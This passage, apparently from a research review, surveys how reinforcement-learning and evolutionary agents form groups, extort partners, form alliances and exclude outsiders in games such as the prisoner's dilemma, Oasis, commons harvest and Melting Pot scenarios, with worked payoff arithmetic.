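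Agents who knew for certain that they faced one of their own kind treated it worse. Weis and colleagues explain this by extortion, which here means steering an adaptable opponent into cooperating on unfair terms. They first trained an agent against fixed programs only, so that it learned to adapt to whatever opponent it met, and then froze its weights. A new learner trained against this frozen agent learned to exploit its adaptability and took the larger share of the reward. With the simpler of the study's two learning methods, the exploiter earned about 1.25 points a round. Under these payoffs, its victim can have earned at most 0.5, half of what mutual cooperation would have given it.

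When two such extorters met, each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and further training strengthened the effect. On this account, agents that have to discover who their opponent is stay adaptable, so they can pressure each other into cooperating. Agents given this information in advance had no need to adapt, so the pressure disappeared. The account is less secure for the simpler learning method, with which pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first but in some runs fell back into mutual defection. The change also tested more than the effect of knowing the opponent's identity, since the agents received the complete strategy of every fixed program along with the flag.

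The flag result shows that an agent can have perfect information about who belongs to its own kind and still defect against them, because recognition only helps if the other side has learned to reward it. The successful agents detected how an opponent responded to them, rather than whether it was one of their own kind. Partway through training they tried to extort opponents that responded to them, which led to more cooperation later in the game, and they mostly defected against fixed programs that did not reciprocate. They would probably have treated a fixed program that cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection as one of their own.

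## When coordinating against outsiders pays

Agents that can recognise their own group have a reason to act together against outsiders only if each of them gets more that way than by leaving the outsiders alone. In a simpler version of the orchard, six agents, three red and three blue, share 12 units of a resource each round, 2 units each. The red agents can also guard the supply, but each guard gives up 0.5 units, and it takes three guards to hold it. If all three red agents guard, they keep the blue agents out and split the 12 units, so each red agent nets $4-0.5=3.5$ and each blue agent gets nothing.

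| Situation | Each guard | Other agents | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody guards | – | 2 each | 12 | 1.00 |
| One red agent guards alone | 1.5 | 2 each | 11.5 | 0.96 |
| Three red agents guard | 3.5 | 0 each | 10.5 | 0.50 |
| Three guard, but two blue agents pass as red | 1.9 | 2.4 for each impostor, 0 for the third blue agent | 10.5 | 0.79 |

When all three guard and no impostor gets in, the red agents gain 4.5 units in total and the blue agents lose 6. Guarding uses up the other 1.5 units and produces nothing. By the harm measure $H$, each outsider loses 2 units, which is all it had.

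A red agent gains from guarding if $4-c>2$, where $c$ is the number of units it loses by guarding, so $c$ must be below 2. A group of $k$ agents gains if $12/k-c>2$. Four agents gain only if $c$ is below 1, and five only if it is below 0.4. If $c$ is 0.5, five agents would therefore do better to let the sixth one in. The smallest group that can hold the supply gains the most.

A lone guard spends 0.5 units on guarding, keeps nobody out and ends the round with 1.5. The last row of the table shows why the guards must also recognise one another. An impostor that gets in takes an equal share without guarding. With one impostor, each guard still nets 2.5, but with two it nets 1.9, less than if nobody had guarded. Guards could recognise one another without relying on colour by admitting only agents already inside.

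### Why learners often miss it

Reward learning can keep this arrangement going once it exists. A red agent that stops guarding sees its income fall from 3.5 to 2 and has a reason to return to its post. Reaching the arrangement is harder. Suppose each of the other two red agents guards with probability $q$, independently of the other. A red agent that guards then earns on average

$$1.5+2q^2,$$

and one that doesn't guard earns 2. Guarding is better only if $q$ is above one half. Early in training, when agents might try guarding in one round out of ten, it earns 1.52. Each agent learns that guarding is a mistake and tries it less often, which makes it a worse choice for the others as well. All three have to explore the same action at the same time, and often enough for the rare successes to outweigh the failures.

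Free riding is a second obstacle. If two guards were enough to hold the supply, the third red agent could eat without guarding and get 4 units while its partners net 3.5. Each would prefer to be the one that doesn't guard. Two of the games in *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test games for reinforcement learners, contain the same incentive. Giving each red agent the group's combined reward would remove the incentive, but it creates what researchers call the lazy agent problem. An agent benefits from its partners' work whether or not it contributes, and it has trouble telling which of its actions helped.

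Betrayal can break up a group. A blue agent with nothing could offer to replace one of the red guards and take only 3 units. The two remaining red agents would then get 4.5 units each and net 4, and the blue agent would net 2.5. No division of the supply is safe from such offers. A safe division would have to give every possible trio at least the 10.5 units it could net by guarding, so two separate trios would need 21 units, but there are only 12. A fixed colour may make a group more stable, since a guard that has learned to respond only to colour will not consider an offer from a blue agent.

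### Groups that spread by copying

Evolutionary models largely avoid the problem of simultaneous discovery, because a successful agent leaves offspring that behave as it does. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents, each with a tolerance and a visible tag, which was a number between 0 and 1. In each generation, every agent had three chances to help an agent drawn at random. Helping lowered its own score by 0.1 and raised the other's by 1, and it helped only if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. The program then compared each agent with another random one, and the higher scorer left an offspring, which occasionally mutated.

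Averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of encounters, although they had no memory and rarely met the same partner twice. At first, intolerant agents outcompeted tolerant ones because they received help from many agents and gave it to few. Then, by chance, small clusters of agents with similar tags formed, helped one another and grew until one cluster made up 75–80% of the population. Each dominant cluster eventually gained a mutant whose tag lay within the cluster but whose tolerance was too narrow for it to help most members. Because those members still helped it, the mutant left many offspring. The offspring shared its tag and helped one another, and the old cluster died out.

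The result depended on agents having enough chances to help and losing little when they did. With one or two chances per generation instead of three, agents helped less than 5% of the time. Raising the helper's loss from 0.1 to 0.3 made almost no difference, but the rate of helping fell to 24.7% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6.

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that the model forced much of this cooperation. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always helped each other, and in an established cluster up to 97% of agents had the same tag. When Roberts and Sherratt repeated the simulation, changing only the minimum tolerance to just below zero so that an agent could refuse everyone, the rate of helping fell to 1.48%. Agents with the same tag were now in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and those that took help without giving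 any became more common.

In a reply published with Roberts and Sherratt's comment, Riolo and colleagues accepted that identical agents in the original model had to help each other, and they reproduced the collapse. They attributed it to how often mutation in the new version produced agents that never help. In the original model, the tolerance of a newly dominant cluster averaged 0.010, and mutations changed tolerance by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, so about one mutation in six would take an agent at that average below zero. When Riolo and colleagues made refusal a separate inherited trait, cooperation emerged, but how much depended on many settings. Tags can therefore support cooperation between agents that are free to refuse it, but 73.6% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

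*The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) models ethnocentrism, meaning favouritism towards one's own group. Each agent has a colour and two separate inherited rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for whether to help neighbours of other colours. Offspring settle next to their parents. Hammond and Axelrod argue that such local interaction lets groups sustain internal cooperation through in-group favouritism, even though each agent would do better by defecting.

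It is doubtful that the colours contribute to that cooperation. In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, Bausch (2015) removed the groups from the model and found that more cooperation evolved without them. He also varied the model's geographical assumptions and found that the original results were sensitive to them. A likely explanation is that neighbours tend to be relatives who inherited the same rules, so an agent that helps its neighbours is usually helping agents with the same rules, whatever their colour. If so, favouritism can spread in a population that would have cooperated more without it.

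### What changes when each agent learns alone

In these models, a tag and the behaviour that goes with it spread together. Riolo and colleagues point out that their model also describes learning in a fixed population, if each agent copies the tag and tolerance of a higher scorer. But an independent learner has no access to another agent's policy, and in most experiments it cannot change its colour. A red agent in the guarding game can improve only its own policy, and it needs two partners who have independently learned to guard.

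Selection also favours agents that do better than others, as it did with the handshake strategies of Knight and colleagues. Suppose guarding used up 3 units. Each red agent would then net 1 unit, and a reward learner would stop guarding because it could have had 2 without it. But the blue agents would have 0, so if every red agent inherited the rule to guard, selection that compared red with blue would still favour the red agents. An evolutionary model can therefore produce hostility that leaves the hostile agents with less, which agents rewarded only for their own harvest have no reason to learn.

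That doesn't make individual learners worse at cooperating in general. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) found that cooperation emerged among Q-learners at much lower returns on contributions than among players that imitate one another. The Q-learners could see whether cooperators or defectors were more common around them. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where learning depends on reputation, agents with more cooperative neighbours develop a stronger preference for cooperating, so clusters of cooperators grow outwards.

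Individual learners can gather in groups without recognising anyone. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), cooperators learned to move towards richer patches. Their presence enriched those patches further, which attracted more cooperators. A clustering index reached 24.7 when only the cooperators learned and 7.9 when defectors learned at the same rate. The cooperators were only following the resource, although their clusters could look like alliances to an observer.

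### Groups without marks

Agents can also divide into groups when nothing distinguishes them at the start. Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code*, gave every pair of agents a closeness $C$ between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. The program repeatedly draws a pair at random. The two interact with probability $C$, and if they do, each cooperates with probability $C$. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 1 and mutual defection costs each 1, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner loses 3. The pair's closeness then changes:

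$$C \leftarrow 1-\frac{1-C}{r}\ \text{ after mutual cooperation}, \qquad C \leftarrow \frac{C}{r}\ \text{ after mutual defection}.$$

If only one agent defects, $C$ stays the same. With $r=3$, a first meeting that ends in mutual cooperation raises closeness from 0.5 to 0.83, and when the two next interact, both cooperate with probability $0.83^2$, or 69%. If the first meeting ends in mutual defection, closeness falls to 0.17. The two then interact only about one time in six when the program draws them again, and when they do, both defect with probability 69%. The chance outcome of a single meeting can thus determine how a pair gets along.

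A second rule turns pairs into groups. After two agents cooperate, they compare how close each is to every third agent. The one with the weaker opinion (a closeness nearer 0.5) moves towards the other's view, so friends come to share friends and enemies. In Gray and colleagues' simulations with 50 agents, the agents always separated completely into distinct groups when both rules operated. Average payoffs were 0 without either rule, 0.24 with reciprocity alone and 0.47 with both.

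Even so, the average rose without a shared resource or any attacks. Agents in different groups mostly avoided one another and defected when they met. Gray and colleagues wrote both rules into the program, so the model provides no evidence that agents trained on reward would learn to judge third parties by their friends' opinions.

### Alliance dilemmas and contracts

Experiments with actual learners support the pessimistic calculations for the guarding game. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* defines an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma that two players face because of how the remaining players behave. The paper examines 1,000 generated three-player games in which each player has two actions and the players divide a fixed total. In 54% of these games, one player could follow a fixed policy that put the other two in an alliance dilemma.

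In Matching, one of these games, a player whose action differs from the other two gets nothing and they get 1/2 each. If all three match, each gets 1/3. Suppose one stubborn player always chooses action 0. The other two would do best by both choosing action 1, which leaves the stubborn player with nothing. But if one of them chooses 1, the other earns 1/2 with either action, and if one chooses 0, the other earns 1/3 by choosing 0 and nothing by choosing 1. Choosing 0 is therefore never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the partner will choose 0. In the experiments, learners that did not start out in the alliance always ended up matching the stubborn player.

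A later experiment tested neural-network agents in a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must give one of its own chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and tied winners split it. If two players exchange chips, they win 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. But a player can accept a gift and not return it. Independent learners stopped giving, and each won 1/3.

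When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied the first player's moves, the first player learned to give, and the two shared the prize. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) describes a similar dependence on reliable partners in a population where some agents are Q-learners and others play tit-for-tat, repeating their opponent's last move. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours preferred defection in every situation. Those with one began to cooperate, and those with two or more always preferred cooperation.

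To study alliances among learners, rather than with a copying program, the Gifting experiments added contracts. On each step, a player could name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two offers matched, the environment forced both players to keep their promises. When only two of the three learners could make contracts, they consistently shared the prize and shut out the third. Compared with a three-way draw, each ally gained 1/6 and the outsider lost its entire 1/3. When all three could make contracts, they competed to be one of the two allies, and rewards fluctuated.

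A more realistic version no longer forced agents to keep their promises, but gave them a penalty of 1 for any promise not kept within six steps. This brought back the problem of early exploration. Untrained agents act at random, break their promises and are penalised, so they learn to avoid contracts before they learn to honour them. The researchers had to make agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time when they were free to sign one. The agents first used contracts to agree that neither would give anything, and only later to exchange gifts.

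In these experiments, agents coordinated and harmed an outsider. The contract system provided recognition by identifying each agent's partner. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, lets the players write their own contracts, as lists of payments and charges for each action, and vote on them. Those contracts apply to all players, so they support general cooperation rather than an alliance against a third party.

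Two players who face a shared adversary can sometimes both gain when one gives the other part of its budget. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) shows this for some General Lotto games, in which each player fights the adversary over a separate set of prizes by spreading a limited budget across them. The donor probably gains because the adversary moves resources away from it and towards the strengthened ally. Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, extended the result to players who know the adversary's budget, or each other's, only up to some factor. At every level of uncertainty, they found games with a transfer that is sure to benefit both players. Uncertainty about budgets therefore need not rule out an alliance, though neither paper examines whether learners would find one.

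### Training with uncertain loyalties

Without contracts, learners need some other reason to become reliable partners. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, provided one by changing what agents receive during training. In each game, agent $i$ gets a weighted mixture of everyone's rewards,

$$\tilde r_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j,$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each agent. The program divides the agents into random groups, some with a single member, and draws random weights within each group. Agents in different groups share nothing. Each agent sees the weights only through random noise, along with how large that noise might be, and the noise differs from agent to agent. Baker then tests the agents in the original game, where each keeps only its own reward and knows it.

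An agent that can't tell whether another is a friend has to watch how the other behaves and respond to that. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained purely on their own reward ended in constant defection. Agents trained with uncertain preferences cooperated with one another and punished opponents that always defected. When both agents saw the same noise, they went back to constant defection, so cooperation depended on the agents having different information. The mixture of opponents that Weis and colleagues used had a similar effect. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also varies the partners, training a selfish learner among agents that differ in how much they care about others' rewards.

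Prisoner's Buddy tests whether such agents form teams. Each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 points each. An agent whose choice goes unreturned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. An agent that sits out earns 0 from its own choice. Before each scored round, the agents have four unscored steps to signal their choices.

If all five agents choose a partner at random, each succeeds a quarter of the time and loses an average of 1 point from its own choice. If another agent chooses it with probability $p$, choosing that agent back earns an average of $2p-2(1-p)$, while sitting out earns $p$, so choosing is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. As in the guarding game, no agent has an incentive to go first. Once a pair has formed, a member can also gain by switching partners. If Alice pairs with Eve while Bob still chooses Alice,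 Alice earns 3 points in that round and Bob loses 2.

Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. Baker's agents split into pairs that usually lasted for most of the game, and more uncertainty in training made the pairs more stable. With five players, at least one agent is always without a partner. If it sits out and nobody chooses it, it gets 0, which is no worse than selfish learners did, so it isn't harmed just because others form a team. It loses 2 points whenever it chooses someone who is already in a pair, and the agent it chose gains a point. Baker measured average reward, the number of agents in teams and how long the teams lasted, but not whether the same agent was left over every time.

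Oasis, a simulated physical world with three agents, comes much closer to group exploitation. Each agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive. It loses 1 unit of health per step and can regain health from a single food source, which provides between 2.1 and 2.7 units a step, enough for two agents but not for three. An attack removes 5 units of health, and an agent can have at most 20. An agent that dies loses 100 points, waits 100 steps at the edge of the area and then returns.

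Selfish learners died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three agents. Agents trained with uncertain preferences died less often and earned more on average, but up to 90% of the deaths in a game fell on one agent. Baker interprets this as two agents forming a coalition and mostly keeping the third from the food. He calls the results preliminary. He also trained fixed teams of two against a single agent. These teams controlled the food more consistently and earned more, so the game allowed better teamwork than the agents without fixed teams had learned.

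The concentration of deaths is good evidence of unequal outcomes but weaker evidence of coordination. The largest share of deaths suffered by one agent tends to rise as deaths become rarer, because in a game with a single death that share is 100%. Agents might also have learned to attack whoever approaches the food from outside. A victim that returns at the edge would then keep dying even if the other two didn't recognise each other as partners. Replacing one of the two with an equally skilled stranger would help to separate these explanations.

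A higher average also doesn't show that the third agent benefited. If its share of the deaths rose from one third to 90%, it died more often unless the total number of deaths fell below 37% of its earlier level. Baker used only positive weights, so no agent gained directly from another's loss during training. But on average, a third of the games with three agents put two in a group and left the other outside, so the agents practiced this kind of alliance.

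## Exclusion in reinforcement-learning commons games

In Baker's Oasis, food appeared at the same rate whatever the agents did. In an orchard, the amount of food also depends on how the agents behave, and an agent that drives others away may save the trees. Perolat and colleagues studied this in their commons game, the basis for later harvest games.

### Rules of the commons game

Up to twelve agents move on a grid with patches of apples. An agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire its beam. It sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. Each apple is worth one point. The beam is 5 squares wide and 20 long (10 in the main training run), and it takes any agent it hits out of play for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the victim can't harvest while it is out, and the shooter loses time chasing and aiming. Keeping one rival out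 for a whole game of 1,000 steps would take 40 hits.

Apples regrow by the rule described earlier, and the trees reset between games, so the agents can ruin one harvest but not the next.

Each agent learns independently by Q-learning, using its own neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. It first acts entirely at random, and the share of random actions then falls steadily to 10%. When Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, it learned to harvest almost as well as possible without exhausting the apples. An agent can therefore learn restraint with this method when no other agents are there to take the apples it leaves.

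### Three phases of training

With many agents on a large open map, training went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first, which lasted about 900 games, naivety. The agents wandered randomly and picked whatever apples they came across, which left plenty to regrow, so efficiency was already near its peak. They found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it, so peace rose. Sustainability fell slowly as they learned to head for the densest patches.

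From about game 900, every agent had become so good at harvesting that the apples were gone by around step 500, halfway through the game. A steady harvest that stopped there would score about 250 on sustainability, compared with 500 for one that lasted the whole game. Efficiency fell to less than half its starting level. Perolat and colleagues call this phase tragedy.

Recovery began at about game 1,500. The agents rediscovered the beam because, with few apples left, hitting a rival could save an apple for the shooter. They first used it when apples were very scarce and later when apples were more and more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. When the experimenters disabled the beam and trained again, sustainability ended considerably lower.

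The hits alone give the trees time to recover, so the agents had not necessarily learned restraint. If each of twelve agents is hit ten times in a game, each misses 250 of the 1,000 steps, and on average only nine are harvesting at any time.

Perolat and colleagues trained some policies that fired the beam and other, peaceful ones that didn't, mixed them in different proportions, and recorded the average return of each kind. After 3,000 games of training, an agent earned more by firing regardless of how many others fired, so self-interest led all of them to fire. But the average return across all players was highest when seven of them did not fire. Once more than five players were peaceful, each additional peaceful player raised the returns of those who fired and lowered the returns of the other peaceful players.

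The peaceful agents lost, but the agents that fired had no shared goal. They competed for the same apples and could hit one another as easily as any other agent, so the outcome only resembles exploitation of one class by another.

### Territory and inequality

An agent that can keep others out of a patch has a better reason to spare it. In the earlier example, picking an apple now meant three fewer later. If $k$ agents share the patch equally, the picker gains one apple and loses $3/k$ from its own future harvest, so it does better to wait whenever

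$$\frac{3}{k} > 1, \quad\text{that is, } k<3.$$

A sole owner would lose all three apples by picking, so it waits. Two sharers would lose 1.5 each, so they also wait. Three sharers do equally well by picking or waiting, and four would each rather pick. In this example, adding one intruder to a patch held by two agents removes their reason to wait.

In the run described earlier, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, kept a healthy stock there and collected more apples. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map. The beam holder's advantage thus came partly from its own restraint and partly from the others' failure to preserve their stock. The comparison doesn't show how much the eleven lost by being shut out, because they might have exhausted the beam holder's area too.

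In the next experiment, every agent had a beam, and the advantage came from walls. The experiment compared four maps, each with twelve agents. The basic map had regions enclosed by walls, each with a single entrance. In the second map, apples were closer together in one region and therefore regrew faster there. The third gave every region two additional entrances, and the fourth had no inner walls. The basic, third and fourth maps had the same apples in the same places, so any differences in their results must come from the walls.

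Inequality was greater where regions had a single entrance. An agent can watch one entrance while it harvests, but not three. The experimenters identified the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 games and followed it through the rest of training. The other agents took a long time to catch up with it on the basic map, and never did on the map with one rich region. With more entrances or no walls, an early lead brought no lasting advantage.

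Walls made exclusion possible on both single-entrance maps, but inequality became permanent only on the map where one region was better than the others. When the regions are equally good, an agent that learns late can take another region and defend it just as well, but when the first agent to learn holds the best region, later learners can't find an equivalent elsewhere.

Perolat and colleagues point out that people have formed similar territories, both in lobster fisheries and in laboratory versions of the commons game. Unlike people, who can negotiate a boundary, these agents could only learn where going further tended to get them hit.

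### What the agents could see

Agents in this game could not recognise groups by colour, because every rival looked red. The network also had no memory and chose each action from the current view alone, so an agent could not recognise a partner by whether it had fired or held back earlier.

Position was the only remaining cue for telling a partner from a rival. An agent could in principle learn to spare whoever stood beside it in a room and fire on whoever stood in the doorway. This would protect a partner without identifying it, but it would also protect a rival who got past the door. The experiments show exclusion and unequal harvests but no evidence of groups. In the runs with walls, each agent that held a region held it alone.

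### Harvest games with company

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents more than 50 games for testing how learners deal with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train their agents on a game and then place them among bots, which are agents the designers trained beforehand and the tested agents have never met. The score is the average return of the tested agents only.

Three of the games are versions of the orchard with slower regrowth. The table gives the average wait for an apple if the number of apples nearby stays the same.

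| Apples within two squares | Commons game of 2017 | Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never regrows | Never regrows |
| One | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Two | 100 steps | 200 steps |
| Three or four | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Five or more | 10 steps | 40 steps |

In Melting Pot, a patch with one apple left is nearly worthless because the next apple takes about a whole game to appear. This makes it more important to save the last few apples and to keep out anyone who would take them.

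In two test scenarios of Commons Harvest: Open, which has no rooms, five tested agents share the orchard with two bots that harvest unsustainably. The bots in one scenario also fire readily, while those in the other never fire because they were penalized for it in training. Agapiou and colleagues describe the solution as harvesting with restraint and hitting the bots whenever they come too close to a patch.

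These scenarios come close to group exclusion. Five agents who trained together have a reason to act against two unfamiliar visitors, and their score doesn't include what happens to the visitors. The agents can identify the visitors by how greedily they harvest, so they don't need a marker of group membership. But a group that drove away two harmless visitors might score just as well, so the score can't be used to tell whether the excluded visitors were harmful.

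*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which proposes a way of steering self-interested learners towards cooperation, reports a result from such a test. The researchers took the best of ten trained agents and ran five copies of it against two exploiting bots, 100 times. The copies averaged a normalised return of 1.63, well above every other method in the comparison. Restraint among the five could produce that result, and so could keeping the two bots away from the apples. Telling these apart would require the bots' own returns. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), the report on the first version of the collection, recommends those returns as a second measure for this kind of side effect.

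In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples grow in rooms that one player can defend. According to Agapiou and colleagues, agents learn sustainable harvesting more easily if they first learn to exclude others. Taking turns in the room could yield just as much in total and share it more evenly, but Agapiou and colleagues have never seen agents learn this by themselves. Their score is an average, so dividing the same number of apples more evenly would not raise it.

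### A room that needs two guards

The only change in Commons Harvest: Partnership is that defending the apples takes two players. The growing area has two entrance corridors, each with a narrow point where a player already inside can easily hit anyone coming in. Two of the seven players start inside. A player hit by a beam leaves the game for a while and comes back outside, so it has to get past the guards to reach the apples again.

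The two insiders depend on each other because outsiders come in if either leaves its door, and the apples run out if either harvests too fast. Both insiders lose in either case. By the arithmetic above, two sharers can each do better by waiting, but only as long as both doors keep outsiders out.

One population of bots for this game defends its own door and harvests sustainably. This is partly because the designers heavily penalised these bots during training for crossing the middle of the growing area, which kept each on its own side. In one scenario, a single tested agent joins six of these bots and has to cooperate with a partner it has never met. A second population also harvests sustainably but fires far more often, and the designers describe it as lacking trust.

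Partnership therefore requires coordination, and when it succeeds, it shuts out up to five players. The arrangement came partly from the extra penalty, so the existence of good partners doesn't show that ordinary learners would discover it. The game also has no fixed groups. Training reshuffled the places from game to game, so an agent's partner in one game could be an intruder in the next. Two agents were partners because both happened to start inside.

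Researchers still use the game, though not always with its original incentives. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), four players harvest in Partnership, but each aims only to collect one apple and never be hit. In the reward version of this task, the first apple earns 1 point and later apples earn nothing. A player loses 1 point the first time it is hit, which cancels the reward for an apple it already has, and it can earn nothing from apples after that. A player can still have a reason to fire in self-defence, but it gains nothing by holding the room after its first apple. Results from this version therefore provide little evidence about exclusion, even though the map and the beam are the same.

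### Painted territories

In Melting Pot's Territory games, each player claims walls by painting them in its own colour, so ownership is visible. In the current version, the paint dries after 25 steps, and each dry wall then gives its owner a reward with probability 0.01 per step. A player with fifty dry walls therefore receives about one reward every two steps. Players can paint over one another's walls and fire a beam. Two hits from the beam permanently destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the game. A removed player's walls become free to claim.

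Removing a player is much more valuable here than in the orchard, where a removed player returns after 25 steps. In the version called Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms that suggest a natural division. If one of them does nothing, the other eight can remove it and share its walls, which gives each an average of 12.5% more walls. But a player that takes the empty room has to defend twice the area, which leaves its own room open to attack, and the fighting can spread from one neighbour to the next. Agapiou and colleagues built a scenario with an idle bot to see whether tested agents can cope with such a windfall.

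The bots used as aggressors got the normal reward with no bonus for firing, but they trained alongside agents that did get one. They became frequent invaders and took their neighbours' walls. An agent can thus learn aggression from the agents it trains with, even when its own reward is only for territory. Agents from a violent training group might then attack strangers that never threatened them.

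Colour identifies individuals within each of these games, but it can't mark a lasting group because every player has a different colour and each agent took different places in different training games. Invasion harms its victim, but the rules give no two players a shared claim to defend. Since removal takes only two hits, two players could remove a third faster than one could, but they would then compete with each other for the victim's walls.

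### Pecking orders

Agents that recognise one another as individuals can divide a resource without walls or guards. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained populations of six agents on a game based on Chicken. In every round the agents form random pairs, and each chooses to attack ("hawk") or yield ("dove"). If one attacks and the other yields, the attacker gets 5 points and the other loses 2. If both yield, each gets 0, and if both attack, each loses 10. Each agent observes only a number that identifies its opponent.

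Suppose an opponent attacks with probability $h$. Attacking earns an average of $5(1-h)-10h=5-15h$ and yielding earns $-2h$, so attacking is better only when

$$h<\tfrac{5}{13}\approx 0.38.$$

Small differences in how agents first treat each other grow as they learn. Suppose agent 3, by chance, attacks agent 5 in half of their early meetings. Agent 5's best response is to yield, and agent 3's best response is then to attack every time, after which neither has a reason to change.

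Rachum and colleagues ran 300 populations of six agents, and each settled into a stable hierarchy. Of the 248 different hierarchies they counted, 17 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The other 231 were simple rankings. Six agents can form 720 rankings, and about 280 random draws from these would produce around 230 different ones. The agents' places therefore look arbitrary, as expected if only early luck separates them.

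The experimenters then replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a share of rounds that ranged from none to all. The more often agents saw the correct number, the more one-sided their relationships became. Because the experimenters changed only this information, the result is good evidence that recognition caused the hierarchies.

The lowest-ranked agent bears most of the losses. If agents couldn't tell opponents apart and all behaved alike, each would attack 38% of the time and lose an average of 0.77 points per round. In a settled ranking, the average results are as follows.

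| Rank | Opponents that yield to it | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 |

Five agents do better than they would without recognition, and the sixth does worse. Each of the five learned separately that number 6 yields, so they are not a coalition, though an observer who saw them attack it whenever they met it might well infer one. The same explanation may also apply to the agent in Oasis that suffered up to 90% of the deaths.

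A hierarchy can also persist after most of its members are replaced. Rachum and colleagues moved some trained agents into a population of beginners, who took over the numbers of the agents they replaced. With two experienced agents and four beginners, a median of 80% of the beginners' relationships with one another matched the old hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rachum and colleagues attribute this to enforcement by the experienced agents, who attack those they used to dominate, so a beginner who resists loses 10 points. This explains how beginners behave towards the experienced agents, but the 80% covers only pairs of beginners, so some of what they learned must have carried over to their relationships with one another. Perhaps a beginner whom both experienced agents attack learns to yield in general, and the other beginners then learn to attack it.

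The experiment shows that agents recognize individuals and that those at the bottom are harmed. It has no groups or joint action, and the agents' past behavior doesn't affect the prize in each round, so there is no resource to deplete.

### Marked groups on one resource

In two other Melting Pot games, both versions of Paintball, a red team and a blue team fight over flags or a central area. Players can't hit their own teammates, and in the flag game the whole winning team shares the payoff. The rules thus provide group recognition and a common interest before any learning. Teams still have to learn to attack and defend together, but the games can't show whether learners would form sides on their own.

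Allelopathic Harvest comes closer. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes sixteen players in a field of 348 berry plants, which start as 116 each of three colours. A ripe berry of a player's favourite colour is worth 2 points and any other is worth 1. Players can change the colour of unripe berries, and a berry ripens faster when more of the field has its colour. Its chance of ripening in each step is

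$$p = 5\times10^{-6}\,b,$$

where $b$ is the number of berries of that colour. If the players eat berries as soon as they ripen, the whole field produces about 0.2 berries per step at the start and 0.6 once it is all one colour.

Everyone therefore benefits from a single colour, but players with different favourites disagree about which. If the players who prefer green ate everything the field produced, they would get about 0.27 points per step from the mixed field, 0.61 from an all-red field and 1.21 from an all-green one. When a majority who prefer red turn the field red, the players who prefer green are better off than they were with the mixed field, but they get about half of what an all-green field would give them. Whether this counts as harm depends, as before, on whether the red field is compared with the mixed field or the all-green one.

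Players can also fire on one another. A first hit freezes the victim for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps costs it 10 points. In one test scenario, a single visitor keeps planting green among residents who prefer red. The designers expect the residents to stop the visitor with their beams, but this describes good play rather than what agents learned. A player's body takes on the colour it last planted, and may turn white when the player eats. Other players can therefore see which colour it has recently supported, but the colour doesn't mark a fixed group because a player can change it by planting something else. The dispute is also over what to plant, whereas in the orchard agents can destroy the supply by eating too much.

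None of these games combines independent learners, fixed and visible groups, a separate reward for each agent and a supply the agents can exhaust, but an adapted version of Partnership would. Eight agents, four red and four blue, could keep their colours throughout training, and each would be rewarded only for its own apples. The program would choose two agents at random to start inside in each game. The two would have the same colour in three games out of seven on average, so the experimenters could compare same-colour pairs with mixed ones.

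Colour would have a use in such a game. A guard that takes a hit reappears outside and has to approach the door like any intruder. Its partner can't recognise it by position and would probably fire. If the partner has learned to spare agents of its own colour, the guard can return to its post, but other agents of that colour can get in too. Each extra agent leaves fewer apples for the guards, so they would gain from sparing their colour only if this kept the doors better defended.

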